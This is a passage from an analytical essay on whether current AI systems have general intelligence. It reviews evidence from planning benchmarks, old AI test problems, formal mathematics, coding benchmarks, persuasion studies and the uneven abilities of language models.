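Some of the disagreement is over how to define AGI. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine a claim close to the one in the Comment, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on learning efficiency or on a full psychological profile, and the evidence was insufficient to judge it under those based on replacing human labour. One person did all the scoring, so the result is best read as an illustration. The difference in definitions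 does explain how Gary Marcus could sign both the reply in *Nature* and the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, since GPT-5 was well short of 100 on that definition too.

The rest of the disagreement is about what we can infer from test results. Chen and colleagues reject their critics' premise that general intelligence requires something beyond broad and competent behaviour, such as efficient learning or human-like mechanisms. In the argument from breadth, they accept premise 3 and the stronger claim in premise 4, because they think general intelligence has already been reached. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject premise 4 because they deny that breadth on tests shows flexible competence. They also weaken premise 3, arguing that if a model's good results in a field disappear when the questions change slightly, it did not perform well in that field to begin with.

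## Language models on the blocks world and other old test problems

General language models can attempt the same block-stacking tasks, river crossings and typed commands as the AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s. These problems are useful again because a tester can enlarge them, rename everything in them and check each answer automatically. If the models' competence depends on familiar questions, they should do worse on the altered versions.

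### From five blocks to several hundred

Until recently, language models did badly on such tests. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a benchmark of planning tasks that includes the blocks world, and they argued in several papers that the models could not plan. They thought a model retrieved something resembling a plan from its training data instead of working out how each action would change the situation. PlanBench's blocks-world tasks are small, with at most five blocks, and need at most 16 steps (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025). When testers disguised the tasks by changing the names of objects and actions, the models of the time failed almost completely.

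Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set much harder tasks. Their study began as a research note in 2025 and now includes models from 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for programs called planners, and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that the tasks could not have been in any model's training data. The blocks-world tasks involve from 5 to 477 blocks.

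Each task comes as two files in a formal language called PDDL. The domain file lists the kinds of object, the relations between them, and the actions, with the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. A "drive" action, for example, needs a truck in one city and a road to another, and changes the truck's location. The task file lists the particular objects, the starting situation and the goal. A classical planner takes any such pair of files and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Language models are therefore being compared with a method that is general in the same sense as the General Problem Solver, rather than with a program written only for blocks.

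The language models received the same two files, along with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt at each task and no tools. A separate program checked every plan step by step. The planners had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. In the table, "disguised" means that random strings replaced all the names. Scorpion Maidu solved the most tasks of any planner, and disguising the names does not affect it.

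| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Serving sandwiches to children | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
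| Collecting spanners | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total of 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, a lead so small that the result is best treated as a draw. Compared with the best of the study's three planners in each domain, it was ahead in four domains and behind in the other four. Choosing the best planner for each domain would have brought the planners' total to 253 tasks. Chance also seems to move the scores by a few tasks, since an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 35 blocks-world tasks with the normal names and 39 with the disguised ones.

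Even a draw is a large change from the PlanBench results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5, which came out less than four months later, solved 205.

The language models used far more computation than the planners. The planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically needed only seconds for a task they could solve. DeepSeek-R1, an open model in the same study, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of specialised memory to run, and it solved only 157 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues estimate the difference in energy and time at several orders of magnitude.

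The planners' time limit can determine the result of such a comparison. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning for robots, reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 tasks in a hard blocks-world set, taking about 102 seconds each, while two classical planners solved 22 and 13. But the planners were stopped after 300 seconds, a sixth of the time Corrêa and colleagues allowed. The choice of model matters too. On another set of blocks-world tasks with safety rules, the small model GPT-5 Nano solved only 18%.

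### What the random names test

In the ordinary files, a fact such as "on b7 b4" resembles English. A model might draw on text about objects resting on other objects, or imperfectly reproduce a textbook plan that uses the same words. After the renaming, the fact might read "xqz k41 r09", and only the rules of the domain define "xqz". A model that still finds a plan has to derive it from the structure of the rules.

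Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks in total when the names changed, a drop of about 6%. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, a drop of about a quarter, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer, a drop of about two-fifths. The models therefore rely on the meanings of words, but Gemini, the strongest, relies on them very little. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

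Corrêa and colleagues examined the reasoning that Google shows to users and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain despite the disguise. It might, for instance, identify Sokoban from a grid of objects that an agent can push but not pull. It consistently identified four of the eight domains: blocks, tiles, Sokoban and package delivery. A model that identifies the blocks world can apply strategies from its training data, so the test no longer measures only its ability to reason from the rules.

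In the table, the model's total fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains that it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four that it never named. It lost seven tasks in each group, so recognition does not seem to explain why it did so well. This is a rough check, and it assumes that a model mentions a domain whenever it recognises one, which may not be true.

### Any plan and the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. In the blocks world, this allows the shortcut of unstacking everything and then building upward, which Gemini often used. Nobody wrote the shortcut into the model for these tasks, as an early AI programmer would have had to, but its training text probably included it.

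The shortcut can take many more moves than necessary. Suppose ten blocks form a single tower and the only change required is to put the top block on the table. The shortest plan has one move. The shortcut takes 17, with nine to unstack the tower and eight to rebuild it from the other nine blocks.

Finding the shortest plan gets hard when blocks obstruct each other. Suppose block A is on B and block C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Each block that has to move is sitting on the other's destination, so one of them must go to the table first, which makes three moves instead of two. With a single obstruction like this, either choice works. In a large task, many obstructions may overlap, and moving one well-chosen block to the table can clear several at once. The shortest-plan problem is NP-hard because it requires finding the smallest set of blocks to put aside.

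Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind, studied shortest plans in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro tasks in which a few target blocks, buried in different towers, had to end up in one new tower. In most of their tasks, no two targets share a tower and the lowest target already stands on the table. The length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula that counts lifting a block and putting it down as separate steps:

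shortest length = 2 × (number of blocks lying on top of targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

If three targets have 0, 4 and 5 blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22 steps.

| What grows from task to task | Tasks | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and number of towers, and number of targets | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Number of towers, with one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
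| Height of the towers, with a single target | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Number of towers, with two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

In the first three series, 38 of the 43 valid plans were also the shortest possible. The model solved all 15 of the easiest tasks in the first series, in up to 422 steps, but only one of the 18 harder ones. For the second and fourth series, the main text of the study gives a success rate of about 58%, which does not match these counts.

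Finding the shortest plan is easier than it sounds in the first three series, because each target has its own tower and no obstructions overlap. Clearing the targets and stacking them in order always gives the shortest plan, and a short program could do it instantly. In the fourth series, where the order in which blocks leave a tower matters more, most of the valid plans were roughly 25–35% too long. Bohnet and colleagues infer that the model falls back on a less efficient routine when the simple one no longer applies. They also report that it outperformed classical planners, but they gave those planners only 60 seconds.

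Their measurements bear on the first of the three questions about a later system, whether the computing it needs stays manageable as problems grow. In successful runs, the model wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, so the amount of reasoning grew in proportion to the plan's length, while the number of possible arrangements grew explosively. For tasks with a simple routine, the model therefore avoids the combinatorial explosion up to plans of several hundred steps, but it mostly fails on longer ones. The study contains little evidence about tasks without such a routine, which is where general search programs failed.

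### Apple's puzzles and the replies

The best-known argument that language models fail on such problems is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, on four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time. The models, all from early 2025 or earlier, included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

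One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. Only one disc may move at a time, and no disc may rest on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the third peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 1,023 for ten.

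All the models did well on small puzzles but solved almost none above a certain size, which was around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disc puzzle, yet it failed a river crossing that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. They concluded that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

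Critics quickly found that Apple's researchers had made a serious mistake by setting some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution and marking every answer to them wrong. In this variant of the missionaries and cannibals problem, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three.

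Lawsen also objected to grading long answers as all or nothing. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 99.99% gives about a 37% chance of a perfect answer, and 99.9% gives less than 0.005%. Scores could therefore collapse because of rare errors in writing out a solution, even if the model can solve the problem. Lawsen noted that this calculation assumes the model does not correct its mistakes.

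In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles but defended their conclusion. The models failed the crossing with three pairs, which is solvable. In the eight-disc Hanoi puzzle, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space for its answer. The researchers also made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable next token, to remove random slips, and its performance collapsed slightly earlier.

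*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not cause a failure. The model still began to fail at about eight discs, which supports Apple's claim. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved discs back and forth endlessly.

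On solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four but struggled with five pairs in a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because two pairs can cross in the four-seat boat and one pair can bring it back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips. With three seats, some pairs have to split up, and the player must check each combination. Adding pieces to a puzzle may therefore make the solution longer without making it harder to find.

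Apple's study showed real weaknesses in the models of early 2025, but later results have weakened its suggestion of a fundamental barrier. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for running a lift. Although this task differs from the Tower of Hanoi, the result rules out a general ceiling of a few hundred steps. Apple also barred the models from writing and running programs, because it was studying unaided reasoning. A system free to choose its tools could solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few lines of code.

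### Chess and SHRDLU's dialogue

The evidence on chess is older and mixed. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a knockout tournament for eight general language models, none of which could consult a chess program. OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final. Kimi K2 forfeited all four games of its match because it repeatedly failed to produce a legal move. The chess programs of the 1950s made only legal moves, because their programmers had written the rules into them. The tournament is a poor guide to how well the models of 2026 play, because it ranked the entrants only against each other and developers have since replaced all eight.

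Christopher Hesse also reran SHRDLU's published dialogue with OpenAI's models, as described on his December 2025 web page, *Blocks world models*. He gave the models a list of facts about the simulated table and three commands for the hand, then typed in Winograd's original sentences. Out of a possible 41, GPT-5 Pro scored 38, GPT-5.1 scored 32, and the small GPT-5 Nano scored 13, the same as a modern translation of the surviving SHRDLU code. A recorded replay of the original demonstration scored 40.

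These scores are only illustrative. Hesse calls his marking "a bit ad-hoc" and ran each model once. Some questions make sense only if earlier orders succeeded, so one mistake can make later answers wrong. The dialogue has been famous for half a century, and the models' training data may well include it. GPT-5 Pro's run cost about $95 and took almost five and a half hours, or roughly eight minutes per sentence, compared with ten to fifteen seconds for SHRDLU.

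A better test would use sentences that Winograd never published, such as a stranger's questions about the same blocks.

### Who writes the problem down

Another of the three questions is what people have to supply between one problem and the next. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, only the name of the domain and the two PDDL files changed. But a person had written each domain file, with its objects, actions and conditions, much as someone had to for the General Problem Solver. The classical planners also needed only those files, so the language models did not differ from them on this point.

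In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a language model reads a problem description in ordinary words, writes the PDDL files, and corrects them when a checking program reports errors. A classical planner then finds the plan. On the disguised blocks world from PlanBench, GPT-5.4 alone succeeded 33% of the time, while the combined system succeeded every time. People built the system once, and the model then encoded each new problem. No early program could do that encoding, and it is the clearest difference from 1960s AI in any of these studies.

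Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% on the same disguised tasks without a planner. The gap between it and GPT-5.4 is surprising, especially as the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged 77% across four kinds of PlanBench task, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4. Different default settings for how long each model reasons may explain this. Another language model also graded the answers, and when La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same answers again, some scores changed by up to 12 percentage points.

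These tests don't answer the remaining question, about everyday knowledge, because they are closed domains whose files contain every relevant fact. The sandwich tasks list which children have allergies, so a model can solve them without knowing what an allergy is. Everyday knowledge matters when someone has to turn an ordinary request into such a file. In a trip-planning benchmark that La Malfa and colleagues also used, the official answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but GPT-5 counted it only for the city of departure. The graders marked its plans wrong, though most travellers would probably have accepted either reading.

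## Performance in code, mathematics and science

Defenders of today's forecasts support premise 3 with new theorems, working software and scientific research rather than tasks like stacking blocks. The premise concerns one system that performs well in many fields, so it matters which system produced each result. Results from a program built only to prove theorems don't support it. A result from an unreleased general model gives it some support, but people outside the company cannot check how well that model does anything else.

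### Open problems on a fixed budget

Some early claims about AI and unsolved mathematics were careless. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, replied that the model had only found existing research he had missed.

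Bloom later helped the research group Epoch AI design a stricter test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how he chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems in his catalogue, looking for ones that were both important and difficult. He estimated that AI had so far solved only three to five problems of this standard.

The first problem in the catalogue is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of the largest member of the powers-of-two set of the same size.

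Epoch gave the problems to the models in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Fifty of the problem statements came from a Google collection. An AI system wrote the other 18 and Bloom checked them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 for computing. It could use a computer algebra system and consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but it had no internet access. An attempt succeeded only if the model produced a Lean proof or disproof that passed the checks.

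Epoch tested five general models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved the other at a cost of $247.

Outside the scored test, Epoch also gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. The model solved the same two problems every time it tried them. It solved three others in some attempts, including the one about totals, which it disproved. Each of those solutions cost more than $300. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems solved none of them. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Larger budgets therefore helped a little, but most of these problems seem to have been well beyond Astra, not just too expensive to solve for $300.

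Writing the proof in Lean is extra work that mathematicians do not normally do. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem in May 2026, the proof took 18 pages in English. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof used a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model might therefore find a proof but use up its budget before it finishes formalising it.

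Epoch supplied the papers and the mathematical software, which amounts to some rebuilding if adding a tool for one field counts. But the model itself was a general one, and nobody adjusted the set-up between problems in the scored run. By 29 October the number of problems solved, with or without AI, had risen to 17. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### Hundreds of manuscripts from an unreleased model

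On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, with an announcement titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results in most areas of mathematics. An internal model, still unreleased in late November, had attempted about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. That would be about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

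The company also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid service. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating the single-agent claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results.

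Some of the results have had much more checking than others. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, as thezvi (2026) points out in *New Math from OpenAI*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

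People still have to check that the statement in a Lean proof matches the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet done this for these results. The written paper may also differ from the code. In September OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code does not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

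Experts have looked closely at one of the October results, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. The function's zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The important zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 says that this real part is always exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver of the range. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

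Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. But according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the proof did not come from the standard procedure that produced most of the release, and people edited the paper to make it readable.

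The manuscripts show breadth within mathematics but are little evidence of breadth across fields, because only OpenAI can test whether the same model translates contracts well. Meta's results are less spectacular but in one way more useful for premise 3. Meta says that its general model Muse Spark helped mathematicians solve five open problems through the ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Users can also give Muse Spark other kinds of work through that window. The proofs described in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) are not evidence of the breadth of general models, because they came from AxiomProver, a specialised system.

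### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared it correct.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and a bug in one would be unlikely to appear in all the others.

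Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof for about six weeks, steering the search towards certain ideas while Claude proposed and developed arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He says that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he does not yet understand the whole proof. Because the two worked together, it is hard to tell how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner or none.

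Explaining the proof has taken longer than checking it. Within a day of the announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had run his own checks and found no errors. His draft guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

### Software that passes tests and software that people use

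General models lead in software as well as mathematics. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of overall capability, with separate versions for different fields. Its *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The same model is therefore at or near the top in both fields, as premise 3 requires, provided that the benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure.

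SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the best-known coding benchmarks, had serious faults. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives the code and a description of what is wrong, and must write a repair that passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. This is about a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower a model's score and training on the problems raises it, so correcting the score requires knowing the size of both effects.

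Better tests would still not measure whether anyone wants the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that when programmers used AI, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Given this gap, the volume of code is a poor measure of how much useful software AI produces. The gap does not prove that the models write bad code, because people still have to decide what to build, review the result and find users for it, and some of the extra code may belong to experiments that nobody meant to release. A 30% rise in releases is also a large effect.

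### Research and persuasion

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested general models on two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

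There were only two cases, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. The outcome is still informative because the agents managed the engineering but failed to produce findings that specialists would accept. A benchmark that scored only the engineering would have counted both cases as successes.

Some results that look like science are mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists accepted the result in November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten calls the proof a very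 important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments.

The best evidence from open-ended language is about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Success depended on how people responded rather than on a checking program, so the result extends premise 3 beyond work that a machine can mark. It does not show that the systems gave good advice, since a persuasive message can be false.

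### How models learn from checked answers

Sceptics can accept the results in mathematics and code and still argue that the two fields are just new toy domains. In both, a program can often mark the answers, and developers use those marks to train their models.

Suppose a model attempts the same problem eight times and a checking program marks two of the answers right. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the training program subtracts this average from each score, which gives +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the reasoning in the two successful attempts more likely and that in the other six less likely. No person has to write out a solution or read the attempts, so the developer can repeat this over a huge number of problems.

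If all eight of the model's attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The developer therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve, and a test that is hard to pass with a wrong answer. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program similarly used the difference in pieces as a fixed standard for its learning.

No such program can mark an essay or a research plan. Developers can instead use ratings from people, which are slow and expensive to collect, or scores from another model, which may reward work that only looks good. If checked answers caused most of the recent progress, mathematics and code should improve faster than work that depends on judgement.

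### Are mathematics and code toy domains?

A toy domain has closed objects, complete rules, a testable goal and a representation that someone has prepared, and it is also small.

The objects in a Lean proof are closed in the sense that they must all come from definitions the language allows. But SHRDLU's users could combine its words to define little more than simple structures such as a steeple, whereas Lean's basic notions are enough to define the zeta function and everything else in Alpöge's proof. A program's source code is also closed, since it has to follow the rules of its programming language, but once the program is in use it has to handle unfamiliar files, unreliable networks and customers' mistakes.

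The rules are complete in Lean, where the kernel accepts or rejects every step. A programming language likewise determines what most instructions do, but not how another company's service will respond next year or how a user will interpret an error message.

Critics mainly have in mind a testable goal, which Lean supplies and ordinary mathematical writing does not. OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. On a second set of ten, the best model got "six or seven" basically right, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, whereas a proof checker would give an exact count. In software, tests only approximate the goal, and the faults in SWE-bench Verified show how poor the approximation can be.

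Today's systems differ most from the early ones in how little of a problem's representation people have to prepare. People gave the Logic Theorist the formulas, the rules and a list of earlier theorems in a helpful order. Epoch supplied a Lean statement of each problem, but Astra had to find its own intermediate steps and decide which earlier results to use. OpenAI's October prompt gave instructions in plain English, and the model produced whole papers. Software faults are also described in ordinary words, and the surrounding code is whatever the programmers happened to write.

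Research in Lean, like formal mathematics as a whole, is a closed domain but not a toy one, and software in use is not a closed domain. The critics are wrong to call these domains toys, but a narrower version of their worry remains. Models may have become very good at tasks that a program can grade, and may improve much more slowly at other tasks. The persuasion study is evidence against a sharp boundary between the two, while the rejected research is evidence for one.

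### Whether the skill carries over

People who disagree about what the Riemann proof implies still draw nearly the same line between tasks that can be reliably tested and tasks that cannot. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI itself. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the opposite possibility, that models might solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both views could be right, since a wedding plan can't be definitively tested before the wedding. AI research involves both kinds of task. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents succeeded at the engineering but failed to draw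 sound conclusions.

OpenAI's manuscripts allow a comparison, within the same work, between the logic, which a program can check, and the quality of the explanation, which it cannot. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of the texts were so bad that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Other readers were more positive. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile praised how the papers he looked at cite other authors.

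This pattern fits the critics' view that models become skilled at work that programs can grade. But OpenAI may simply have put little effort into presentation, which it has promised to improve in later releases. The model may also have some skill at choosing problems, which no program grades. Several mathematicians suspected that it had posed some of the questions itself, because they thought these were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have asked. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not respond to a question about this.

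Premise 3 does not require skill to carry over from one field to another. A model could learn mathematics from checked answers and persuasion from human ratings and still be one system that performs well in both. Carry-over matters for premise 4, which predicts how quickly the remaining gaps will close. If training on mathematics also improves legal judgement, progress in fields with checkable answers helps predict progress elsewhere. If it does not, developers will need a separate source of training for each kind of judgement.

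In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields. They compared more than twenty open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved in mathematics had not made similar gains in other fields. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on mathematics alone. Copies rewarded for correct answers also did well in other fields, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of their general ability.

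The training method therefore seems to matter as much as the subject, and the gains that carried over to other fields came from the method that relies on checked answers. This is encouraging for defenders of today's forecasts, although a small model from 2025 may be a poor guide to the largest models of 2026. The other fields included science questions, coding and following instructions, which all have their own scoring rules. The experiment did not test whether rewards for correct mathematics would also improve work that only people can judge, such as an essay or a research plan.

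## Uneven abilities within one system

A system that leads in mathematics and code can still fail at tasks most people find easy, so critics say that the breadth in premise 3 is incomplete. A system's abilities are usually called jagged when it does very well on some tasks but fails on others that people find similar or easier. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as performing at expert level on many challenging tasks while failing at others that are simple for most people.

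A single weakness does not refute Premise 3, because the premise does not claim that today's systems are good at everything. It would be refuted if the systems had so many weaknesses that they no longer performed well in most fields. Breadth is also less valuable if nobody can predict where the weaknesses are. People may look at the same model and judge it differently. *On Jaggedness* (2026) observes that some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and that this choice shapes their whole outlook.

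### Three kinds of unevenness

Unevenness between fields is the easiest kind to see. In the ten-ability profile, GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A reader of the profile knows not to rely on the model for work that needs such memories.

A model can also perform unevenly on similar tasks in one field. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, gave language models 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force, and asked for as many different ideas as possible. Each run continued until an idea was incoherent or too close to an earlier one. Weak models produced few ideas on every question. Strong models produced a great many on some questions and very few on others, and much of their higher average came from the questions where they produced the most. Gemini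 2.5 Pro did well on condensed matter physics but worse on nanoscience.

This pattern may be partly arithmetic. A count of ideas cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its range tends to widen as the average rises. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a scientist who saw one of the strong models do well on a few questions would have had little idea how it would do on the next.

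The strangest unevenness is between different wordings of the same task. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which models changed their answers when testers reordered the information, rephrased the question or added an irrelevant detail. In some tests, models had to predict what a person with a false belief would think or do. Newer models passed many of the standard versions of these tests, but small changes could still make them fail.

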